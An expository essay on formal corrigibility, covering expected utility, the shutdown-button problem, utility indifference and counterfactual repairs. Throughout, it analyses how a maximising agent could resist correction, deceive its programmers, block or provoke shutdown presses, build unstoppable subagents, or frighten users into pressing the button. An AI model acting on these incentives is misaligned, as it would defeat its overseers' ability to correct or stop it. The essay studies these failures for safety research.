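# Corrigibility and utility functions: which properties formal models of correctable agents capture, and which they miss

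## What corrigibility asks for and what a utility function is

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate, and preferably assist, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea to AI research. The paper starts from the problem that programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt. They will therefore need to stop the system and change it, but a sufficiently capable system might be able to prevent them. Making a simple program halt at the press of a button is easy, but it is harder when the system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second system that has no button.

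Most formal work on corrigibility models the system as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. By default, such an agent has reasons to resist correction. Some researchers have looked for scores that remove those reasons and still leave the agent useful, while others have given up on using a single set of scores. Judging either approach requires knowing what the scores are and what a corrigible agent should do.

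### Expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. A bare ranking is not enough for an agent that has to choose between risks, because it also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find the distances. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. To place Bangkok, offer her a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust $p$ until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at $p = 3/4$, Bangkok has utility 3/4, since $3/4 \cdot 1 + 1/4 \cdot 0 = 3/4$. The general formula for the expected utility of a lottery $L$, with outcomes $O_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, is

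$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

If she maximises expected utility, she will give up Bangkok for an 80% chance of Cardiff (0.8 against 0.75) but keep it if the chance is only 70%. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and all her choices stay the same. This freedom is harmless with one utility function but causes difficulties when designers try to combine two.

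Why should anyone's preferences fit numbers of this kind? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. There are no pairs it cannot compare.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
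- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when one mixes both with the same chance of some third option.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value always ranks the options as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent computes expected utilities. It may do so, or the function may be only a compact description of its choices.

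All four conditions have critics. A well-known defence of transitivity is that an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, minus the payments. The case for completeness is weaker. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires it, and it's hard to say why a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth taking for ten dollars. People do take such a chance when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though the implication sounds wrong at first.

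A famous case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. A second choice removes the payment on those 66 tickets from both options, which leaves 34 tickets out of 100 that pay 2,400 or 33 that pay 2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. Independence rules this pattern out, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. These disputes matter for corrigibility because some later proposals deliberately drop an axiom, completeness in one case and continuity in another.

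### Why a maximiser protects its goal

Suppose an agent maximises $U$, and its programmers realise that they should have written a different function, $U^*$. In an invented example, the agent expects to achieve 100 units of $U$ if it carries on, and 20 if the programmers rewrite it to pursue $U^*$. The agent uses $U$ to decide whether to allow the rewrite, so it will prevent the rewrite if doing so loses it fewer than 80 units. The programmers' intentions don't enter the calculation. As Soares and colleagues stress, the agent may know that its programmers meant $U^*$ and still have this reason to resist. It also has a reason to deceive them, for example by acting as a $U^*$-maximiser until it is strong enough to stop. Shutdown is similar, because an agent can achieve more of almost any $U$ if it keeps running.

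People reason this way too. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a pill that would make you want to commit murder. Your future self would be content with the change, but your present self makes the choice and refuses.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, accepted in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the general claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so serves those goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent never neglects the means to a goal it holds. This may well be right about what rationality forbids, but it is less reassuring about the agent in the example, which compares the rewrite with the alternatives while $U$ is still in force and picks the highest score. For that agent, exceptions to goal preservation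 have to come from the content of $U$, so Soares and colleagues claim only that the incentive exists "in most cases".

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of correcting bad behaviour with penalties, such as penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button or building agents without buttons. The agent still gains if the programmers wrongly believe that $U = U^*$, so a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the formal definition of deception. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built an agent that searches for ways to defeat them. Soares and colleagues compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster because it burns bread. They want an agent in which the incentive for such behaviour never arises, which is a much stricter standard than having a penalty that usually outweighs it.

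### Four properties and five conditions

Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent informally by four properties, which they offer as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agents it builds must be corrigible as well.

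They then turn to a smaller problem that they can state exactly. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which is their first and possibly mistaken attempt to score ordinary work, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which scores shutting down properly. The task is to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets five conditions:

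1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The second list adds the third and fifth conditions, so it is not a formal version of the first. Without the third, an agent that found shutdown attractive could misbehave to provoke it. The fifth excludes a machine that never does anything, which would otherwise pass.

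The five conditions also omit parts of the informal properties. Under the first informal property, an agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or shut it down. These conditions concern only shutdown, and an agent can satisfy them without offering any help. They rule out manipulation only when it affects the button, so an agent that misleads its programmers about the quality of its work, without changing the chance that they press the button, violates none of them. The conditions require successors to obey the button but not to accept a change of goals.

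The model omits repair and reporting entirely. In it, whether the button counts as pressed depends only on what the agent observes. If the wire between the button and the agent corrodes, the agent can't observe a press. An agent that notices the corrosion and keeps working has done nothing to prevent anyone from pressing the button, so it meets the five conditions as written, even though its programmers can no longer use the button to shut it down.

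Soares and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow model, shutdown, which they call a "brute form of correction", because it was small enough to analyse. A utility function that met all five conditions would still fall well short of the agent they first described. They knew of no such function, and their main candidate, which makes the agent indifferent to the shutdown button, does not meet all the conditions.

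Both lists also concentrate on deference, the part of corrigibility that involves accepting correction from others. Another part is self-correction, in which an agent treats its own goals or reasoning as possibly wrong and looks for faults or reports them. Soares and colleagues' ideal included this. They wanted "a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed", but said nobody was close to formalising it, though later authors have tried.

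Either part can occur without the other. An agent might obey the button every time while treating its goal as beyond question. Conversely, Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. This agent has doubts and learns, investigating whether opiates or stimulants work better. Yet it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it never doubts the method its programmers gave it for settling the question. The third informal property, repair and reporting, comes closest to self-correction, but it concerns faults in a safety device, not in the agent's own aims.

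### Outcomes and histories

The outcome that a utility function scores may be the state of the world at some moment, such as how many boxes are in the warehouse at midnight, or a whole history, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in the agent's run. Suppose two runs both end with a full warehouse and a working shutdown button, but in one of them the agent disconnected the button for an hour. A function over final states must give both runs the same score unless the disconnection left a trace in the final state. A function over histories can score them differently even without a trace. The shutdown model's $U$ is a simple example of such a function, since it depends on the first action, the observation and the second action.

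Utility functions over histories can represent too many behaviours. Any deterministic behaviour maximises the function that gives a score of 1 to the history that behaviour produces and 0 to every other history, because no history can score above 1.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the same construction works if the function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the behaviour prescribes. Following the researcher Rohin Shah, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed behaviour is compatible with perfectly coherent preferences, so coherence alone does not make an agent goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, and so does a perfectly corrigible robot.

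This limits the argument about goal preservation. The twitching robot's utility function gives it no reason to fend off a reprogrammer unless doing so is already part of its history. The incentive to resist appears when $U$ rewards results that the agent can make more likely by staying in operation with its goal intact. There is reason to expect such functions in practice, because developers train systems to get things done, which selects against behaviour that goes in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the pressure towards coherence also pushes agents in this direction. Even if she is right, that pressure doesn't guarantee the outcome, so a designer could still aim for something else.

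A utility function for corrigible behaviour therefore always exists in principle, but its existence proves very little. The function that gives 1 to the right history is useless as a design, because programmers would already need to know what the agent should do in every situation to write it down. The important question is whether people can specify a suitable function without that knowledge. The function should also be stable, so that the agent has no reason to edit it away or leave it out of a successor, and natural, roughly in the sense that a fairly simple rule generates the scores and fits with whatever makes the agent competent.

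*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls corrigibility "anti-natural". It argues that an agent solves hard problems by finding plans nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle. This argument is about what problem-solving involves, and it doesn't show that every simple rule for corrigibility must fail. Small formal models are a good place to test whether such rules fail, because one can write a rule down and work out what a maximiser would do with it.

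## A shutdown button and two utility functions

In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The observation shows the state of the button and possibly other things. The agent assigns probability $p(o; a_1)$ to observing $o$ after taking action $a_1$. Because this probability depends on $a_1$, the agent can use its first action to make a press more or less likely.

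The agent plans backwards. For every combination of first action and observation, it works out which second action would score highest, and we can call that action $A_2(a_1, o)$. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected score, given that it will follow up in this way:

$$A_1 = \arg\max_{a_1} \sum_o p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)).$$

The function $U$ has to combine $U_N$, the score for normal work, with $U_S$, the score for shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume somebody can write $U_S$, which they admit is unrealistic. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has started might require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

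### Switching from one function to the other

The obvious combination scores a run by $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and by $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can instead spend 1 unit of work on blocking the button or forcing a press.

If a proper shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 5$, while blocking it guarantees 9, so the agent blocks it. If a proper shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone gives 15 and forcing a press gives 20. The unit of work spent on forcing the press doesn't reduce the 20, because work no longer counts once someone has pressed the button.

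The two versions of $U_S$ differ only in their zero point. Once $U_S$ is on the same scale as $U_N$, the zero point determines whether the agent tries to prevent the button press or cause it.

Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper generalise the two cases. Take any trick that lowers the chance of a press at some cost in normal work. There is always a value for shutdown low enough to make the trick worthwhile. Let $v$ be the value of normal work without the trick, $\chi$ the cost of the trick, $q$ the chance that nobody presses if the agent does not interfere, and $\delta$ the amount by which the trick raises that chance. The agent uses the trick whenever shutdown is worth less than

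$$v - \chi - \frac{q\chi}{\delta}.$$

In the example this is $10 - 1 - 1 = 8$. Likewise, any trick that makes a press more likely becomes worthwhile if shutdown is valued highly enough.

The range between the two thresholds is safe. In the example, if shutdown is worth between 8 and 10, the agent has no reason to give up 1 unit of utility for either trick. If blocking the button loses the agent only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10. The less utility the agent loses by interfering, the closer the value of shutdown has to be to the value of continued work, so the natural proposal is to set the two equal.

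This works only briefly with a fixed number, because the programmers would have to know in advance how much utility the agent can get from its work, and that figure changes as the agent learns. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal companion to their paper, makes the same point with a casino game. A blue box holds 100 dollars if a covered coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds 50 dollars, which the attendant chose to match the blue box's expected value. The player gets the red box if anyone presses a button and the blue box otherwise. While the coin stays covered, the player has no reason to care about the button. Once the coin is uncovered, the player wants the button pressed if it shows tails and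 wants to keep everyone away from the button if it shows heads.

### Armstrong's explosives

The balancing idea is older than the three-step model. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on humanity. The threat doesn't deter the AI, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as successfully turning on humanity, it would have no reason to take these precautions, and the explosives would probably still work when the humans needed them.

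Setting those values equal by hand would require the designers to know what defection is worth to the AI. If they knew that, as Armstrong remarks, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and be done. His method needs no such knowledge. Take a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, that comes out as 1 or 0. Group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to $X$. In each group $E$, leave the worlds with $X = 0$ (call them $E_0$) as they are. Shift the score of each world $\omega$ with $X = 1$ (call these $E_1$) by the difference between the two averages:

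$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \bar{u}(E_1) + \bar{u}(E_0).$$

Here $u$ is the AI's original utility function and $\bar{u}$ is its average over a set of worlds, weighted by probability. The two halves of each group now have the same average, so the probability of $X = 1$ does not affect any decision the AI makes before $X$ happens. The designers can then wire the explosives to go off when $X = 1$ and make $X = 1$ very likely.

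Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. He also worried that an AI which came to regard $X = 0$ as impossible would have to average over a set of worlds with probability zero, and the calculation would break down. He expected an AI with the corrected utility function to pass the correction on when it redesigned itself, but noted that this "is not automatically true".

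### The correction term

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as one of the four authors, adapted the method to the shutdown button. They left $U_N$ alone and added a correction $f(a_1)$ to $U_S$:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if not pressed} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if pressed.} \end{cases}$$

The correction has to make the agent's expected utility the same in both cases, whatever first action it takes:

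$$E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1] + f(a_1).$$

Rearranging gives

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for the work it loses in a shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent a button press. The second term subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain under $U_S$, which removes any reason to seek a press. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, describes all indifference results as compensatory rewards equal to the difference between two expected values.

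These expectations depend on the agent's second action, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$, but the definition isn't circular. Since $f$ depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses $a_2$, and adding a constant doesn't change which option scores highest. So after a press the agent chooses exactly as a $U_S$-maximiser would, and one can work out that choice without knowing $f$.

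To see what the agent does first, write $r$ for the probability of a press after $a_1$, $N$ for $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$ and $S$ for $E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$. Then

$$E[U; a_1] = (1-r)N + r(S + N - S) = N.$$

The agent's choice no longer depends on $r$ or $S$. It picks whichever first action has the highest $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone now scores 10. Giving up 1 unit of utility to block the button scores 9, and so does giving up 1 to make a press almost certain. None of these scores depends on the value that $U_S$ gives to shutdown.

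Under the paper's Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press acts like a $U_S$-maximiser, so it shuts down. Under Theorem 4, it will not accept even a tiny reduction in $N$ to change the chance of a press. Under Theorem 5, it chooses the same first action as a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it continues to act like a $U_N$-maximiser. An agent that acts many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, because a fixed correction cannot adjust for wins and setbacks.

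This is a considerable improvement on switching. The programmers don't need to know how much the agent can achieve, and it doesn't matter how easy interference becomes. But the result, $E[U; a_1] = N$, is so simple that it also leads to two serious failures. The agent's first decision no longer depends on $S$, and $N$ is an average only over runs in which nobody presses the button.

### Machinery that does not stop

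Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that safely halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave that feature out. This example comes from Soares and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented. Including the feature takes slightly longer, so the project is worth 99 instead of 100. If the programmers press the button, a shutdown that safely halts the machines scores 0 under $U_S$, while one that leaves them running scores −1,000.

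| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction $f$ | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software without the stop feature. If the button is pressed, that choice causes a large loss under $U_S$, but the correction rises by exactly enough to cancel the loss and then adds the extra unit of work. The agent would make the same choice whatever the probability of a press, and even if the penalty were larger. More generally, Theorem 6 states that the agent prefers one action to another if the first is better by any positive amount $\varepsilon$ under $U_N$ with no press, however much worse it is under $U_S$ with a press.

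*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* also illustrates this with a casino game. A player divides 100 dollars between a red box and a blue box, and a coin flip determines which box the player gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one. The player should put everything in the red box, since any money in the blue box would only replace money the attendant would have added. An agent with the correction treats the shutdown case like the blue box.

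The same reasoning applies when the agent adds hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. It will not preserve its shutdown behaviour if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because $f$ contains $-E[U_S]$, anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the bonus.

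Plain switching, without the correction, does better here. If the chance of a press is 10%, machines that stop have an expected utility of $0.9 \cdot 99 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 89.1$, and machines that don't stop have an expected utility of $0.9 \cdot 100 - 0.1 \cdot 1{,}000 = -10$. The agent writes the stop feature because it cares about what happens after a press, but for the same reason it also cares whether a press happens. The correction makes the agent indifferent to both.

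Other versions of indifference have had similar problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies agents that learn their reward from a human, describes a deliberately naive version. Shutting down gives the agent whatever utility it would expect to receive once it has reached the state where the button matters. The agent could still have a reason to avoid such states or to turn itself into an agent without a button. This version also does not make agents preserve shutdown in their subagents.

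*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference yields an agent that follows shutdown instructions in a weak sense, under three strong assumptions: the human stays vigilant, caution doesn't lower utility, and the agent can still obey at the second step whatever it did at the first. The machinery case violates the last two, because caution lowers utility by one unit and the first action determines whether the machines can stop. *Human Control* also notes that, without such assumptions, an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore it.

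A better formula may not avoid this, because Soares and colleagues trace the difficulty to the conditions themselves. One condition requires the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and another requires it to maximise $U_N$ otherwise. If "otherwise" means that the agent must act exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until someone presses the button, the two conditions conflict whenever obedient successors take extra work to build. A pure $U_N$-maximiser that expects no press would skip that work, so any agent that does the work is not maximising $U_N$.

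A looser reading removes the contradiction by having the agent maximise $U_N$ only among plans that keep it and its successors stoppable. Someone then has to decide how many resources the agent should devote to staying stoppable, because without a limit it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. The programmers could assign a value to stoppable machinery within $U_N$, but they expect to have got $U_N$ wrong, and they would have to foresee every kind of subsystem the agent might build. The machinery example therefore shows that a precise version of the five conditions must specify how much work the agent should give up for a given gain in stoppability, which the original list does not do.

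### Managing the news

The other failure involves the button itself, which is surprising after Theorem 4. Suppose the agent's observation includes the result of a coin toss as well as the state of the button. Under $U_N$, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can just watch the coin, or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the coin flip and the button press are independent. Half of the runs without a press are heads, so $N = 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 5$. If it builds the arm, tails always leads to a press, so every run without a press is heads and $N = 1 \cdot 10 + 0 \cdot 0 = 10$. This value is higher, so the agent builds the arm.

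The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down, but the correction gives the agent the utility it expects in runs without a press, which is now 10. The agent would build the arm even if that used up 4 units of work, because it would still get $10 - 4 = 6$, against 5 for watching. The programmers would lose those 4 units of work, and the machine would turn itself off at the wrong times.

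Theorem 4 rules out only interference that lowers $N$, so it doesn't rule out building the arm, which raises $N$. The proof is correct, but it counts losses only in runs where nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which runs those are.

The same incentive extends beyond the harmless coin example to any gamble. An agent could give up a sure utility of 5 for a one-in-a-million chance of 10, as long as it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the gamble fails. Soares and colleagues describe several worse cases. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointing result, so that the programmers press the button for it. The agent can also have a reason to prevent a press, for example by removing an existing arm that would press the button on heads. And if the programmers would want to shut the agent down after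 an event that $U_N$ rates very highly, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. This last case is the most serious because $U_N$ may be wrong, and the programmers may want to press the button precisely because $U_N$ rates a terrible outcome highly.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints and discusses online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same incentive in terms of belief. An agent that treats a button press as impossible can arrange for the user to press the button whenever something goes wrong, for instance by terrifying them. The agent then concludes that nothing can go wrong.

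Giving the two functions fixed weights doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that always weights $U_N$ at 75% and $U_S$ at 25%, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. This agent can buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if it hits, and then act as though the chance were only 25%.

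Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour with evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Given that nobody presses the button, building the arm is good news, but it doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would happen if nobody pressed the button and everything else stayed the same, might fix this problem. They think the machinery failure is harder to fix, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

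### Acting on a belief it does not hold

Armstrong's later version of indifference gives the agent no reason to use the arm. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers make blocking extremely unlikely, and they give each world in which the signal gets through the same utility as the matching world in which it is blocked. The agent therefore plans as though the random event would always block the signal. It gains nothing from an arm that presses the button on tails, because the coin and the blocking event are unrelated, and learning that the signal was blocked doesn't change the probability that the coin landed tails.

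The same paper extends the method to a change of goals. When the agent switches from a utility function $u$ to another function $v$, it receives a one-off adjustment that adds the utility it would have expected under $u$ and subtracts the utility it now expects under $v$. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure $u$-maximiser before the change and a pure $v$-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

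Soares and colleagues, who cite this work as forthcoming, write that Armstrong's version avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Armstrong's published paper makes a weaker claim about preservation, listing the loss of the value-changing machinery, and subagents built without it, among problems "that may be resolvable with a small tweak". This caution seems right, because a pure $u$-maximiser has no reason to devote resources to machinery that serves only $v$.

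One early suggestion for off-switches was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong rejected this, partly because the belief is hard to define and partly because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. He instead changed the agent's values and left its beliefs accurate, but the agent still acts as if it believed nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin. An agent that receives the same reward whatever it does if the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward.

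Suppose an agent can secure 10 units of $u$ today or 11 tomorrow, and it knows the programmers will give it a different goal tonight. It waits for tomorrow's 11 and gets neither, because by then it no longer pursues $u$. The agent will also give up anything it might value after the change for a tiny gain before it. Armstrong calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, though he accepts that it may be undesirable. It can be bad for the programmers, who presumably want the agent to have something left to work with after they correct it.

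Indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. Armstrong notes that the agent may dismantle it for raw materials, and concludes that designers would have to combine indifference with "more active measures". In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the change of goals, the agent likewise has no reason to preserve the correction, since deleting it would neither raise nor lower expected reward. They suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncancelled to make the correction more stable.

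### The five conditions

The table compares plain switching with the corrected function of Soares and colleagues.

| Condition | Plain switching | With the correction $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Met | Met (Theorem 3) |
| Do not prevent a press | Fails if shutdown is worth too little | Fails: the agent removes whatever would trigger a press after good news |
| Do not cause a press | Fails if shutdown is worth too much | Fails: the agent arranges presses after bad news |
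| Build only successors that obey | Partly met: the incentive shrinks as a press becomes less likely | Fails whenever obedience costs anything (Theorem 6) |
| Otherwise maximise $U_N$ | Fails when the agent gives up work to influence the button | Met in the letter (Theorem 5), but as if no press could come |

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) singles out the failure on successors as the notable result of the 2015 paper. The 2015 authors found that failure harder to repair, but the coin example also matters because it shows indifference failing to meet the two conditions it was designed to meet.

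In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops one of those conditions, that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. On that view, the arm is not a fault in itself. But the agent in the coin example seeks shutdown when $U_N$ turns out lower than expected, and if $U_N$ is badly wrong, a catastrophe may score highly on it. The agent would then have a reason to keep the button from being pressed, which Thorstad's version of the problem still forbids.

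None of the six theorems proves that a better combination is impossible. Soares and colleagues say only that perhaps no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ in this form can meet all five conditions, and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one commenter argues that the problem becomes somewhere between hard to reason about and unsolvable in a toy model that assumes expected-utility maximisation and a clean split between beliefs and goals. Another replies that the theorems behind expected utility are still the best available for modelling rational agents. The failures above don't settle whether the framework is at fault, since every agent in them is a maximiser by assumption.

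A comment on Arbital's article raises a different objection. The commenter thought research on corrigibility was aimed at a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model, and says that indifference addresses only some symptoms of lacking it. The three-step model supports this, because a press changes which function the agent maximises but the agent never treats the press as evidence that $U_N$ was wrong.

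## Repairing indifference with counterfactual rewards

Soares and colleagues suggested removing the motive for the button-pressing arm by replacing a condition with a counterfactual. Conditioning on "not pressed" selects the runs in which the button stayed up, which makes whatever kept it up more likely. An intervention, written $do(\text{not pressed})$ in causal modelling, sets the button's position independently of its causes, so earlier events, such as a coin toss, keep their ordinary probabilities.

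In the coin example, conditioning made the arm worth 10. Intervening makes it worth only half as much:

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed}); \text{arm}] = 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 5.$$

Under the intervention, the arm still swings when the coin lands tails, but the button doesn't move. Building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching the coin, so the agent won't give up anything to build it. The agent also won't trade a sure 5 for a one-in-a-million chance of 10, because that chance is now worth 0.00001 regardless of how the agent wires the button.

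It matters where in the utility function the intervention goes. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in 2024, quotes an early formula:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N + E[U_S \mid do(\text{pressed})] & \text{if not pressed} \\ U_S + E[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed})] & \text{if pressed.} \end{cases}$$

This formula has no minus sign in front of $U_S$, so it does well on the construction machinery from the previous section. Machines that stop score $99 + 0 = 99$, and machines that don't stop score $100 - 1{,}000 = -900$. A large enough error in $U_N$ could still outweigh the 1,000, though. The agent also still prefers using the arm to watching, because the compensation insures it against tails. With the arm, it gets 10 on heads. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 5 as compensation, because that is what it expected before the toss. Leaving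 out the shutdown term, which is the same either way, the arm is worth 7.5 and watching is worth 5.

Designers can remove the insurance by holding the button's state fixed throughout the agent's planning, as Wentworth and Lorell do. They can also calculate the compensation after the coin lands, in which case pressing the button after tails earns the agent nothing.

### Compensation from the moment of the press

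Koen Holtman chose to recompute the compensation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. His agent receives a reward at every step, and its utility is the sum of those rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The reward function sits inside the agent's world, where events can change it. Write a state of the world as $rx$, where $r$ is the reward function now in the agent's core and $x$ is everything else. The agent chooses

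$$\pi^*(rx) = \arg\max_a \sum_{sy} p(rx, a, sy)\,\big[\,r(rx, sy) + \gamma V(r, sy)\,\big],$$

where $p(rx, a, sy)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $rx$ to the next state $sy$. The term $V(r, sy)$ scores the future by the present function $r$, but assumes that the agent will act on whatever function $s$ it has by then. The agent therefore has a maximiser's usual reason to protect $r$. Nothing could alter the utility function in the 2015 model. Holtman thinks this partly explains why the agent in that model had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

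The agent follows a normal reward function $R_N$ before a press and a shutdown reward function $R_S$ from the press onwards. At the step of the press it also receives a balancing term:

$$f_c(rx) = V(R_N, R_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x).$$

The first term is what an agent with $R_N$ would earn from this state on, and the second is what an agent with $R_S$ would earn. The agent then earns the second amount by shutting down properly, so its total is $V(R_N, R_N x)$, the same amount it would have earned by continuing from this state.

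Holtman tested the balancing term in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. If the agent doesn't interfere, they press it after six steps. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the balancing term, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With the term, it never lobbied at any of the five lobbying strengths tested, and it switched to electric cars once people pressed the button.

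He also simulated the arm as part of a gamble. If the agent wins, one step's production doubles, and if it loses, that step produces nothing and the arm presses the button. An agent with a version of the 2015 correction took the gamble at every chance of winning from 30% to 70%. The agent with $f_c$ refused below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted above it, as it would have done without a button. When it accepts, it still gets the arm, which comes with the gamble and requires no extra resources. So $f_c$ removes the agent's incentive to seek a button press but doesn't discourage it from causing one.

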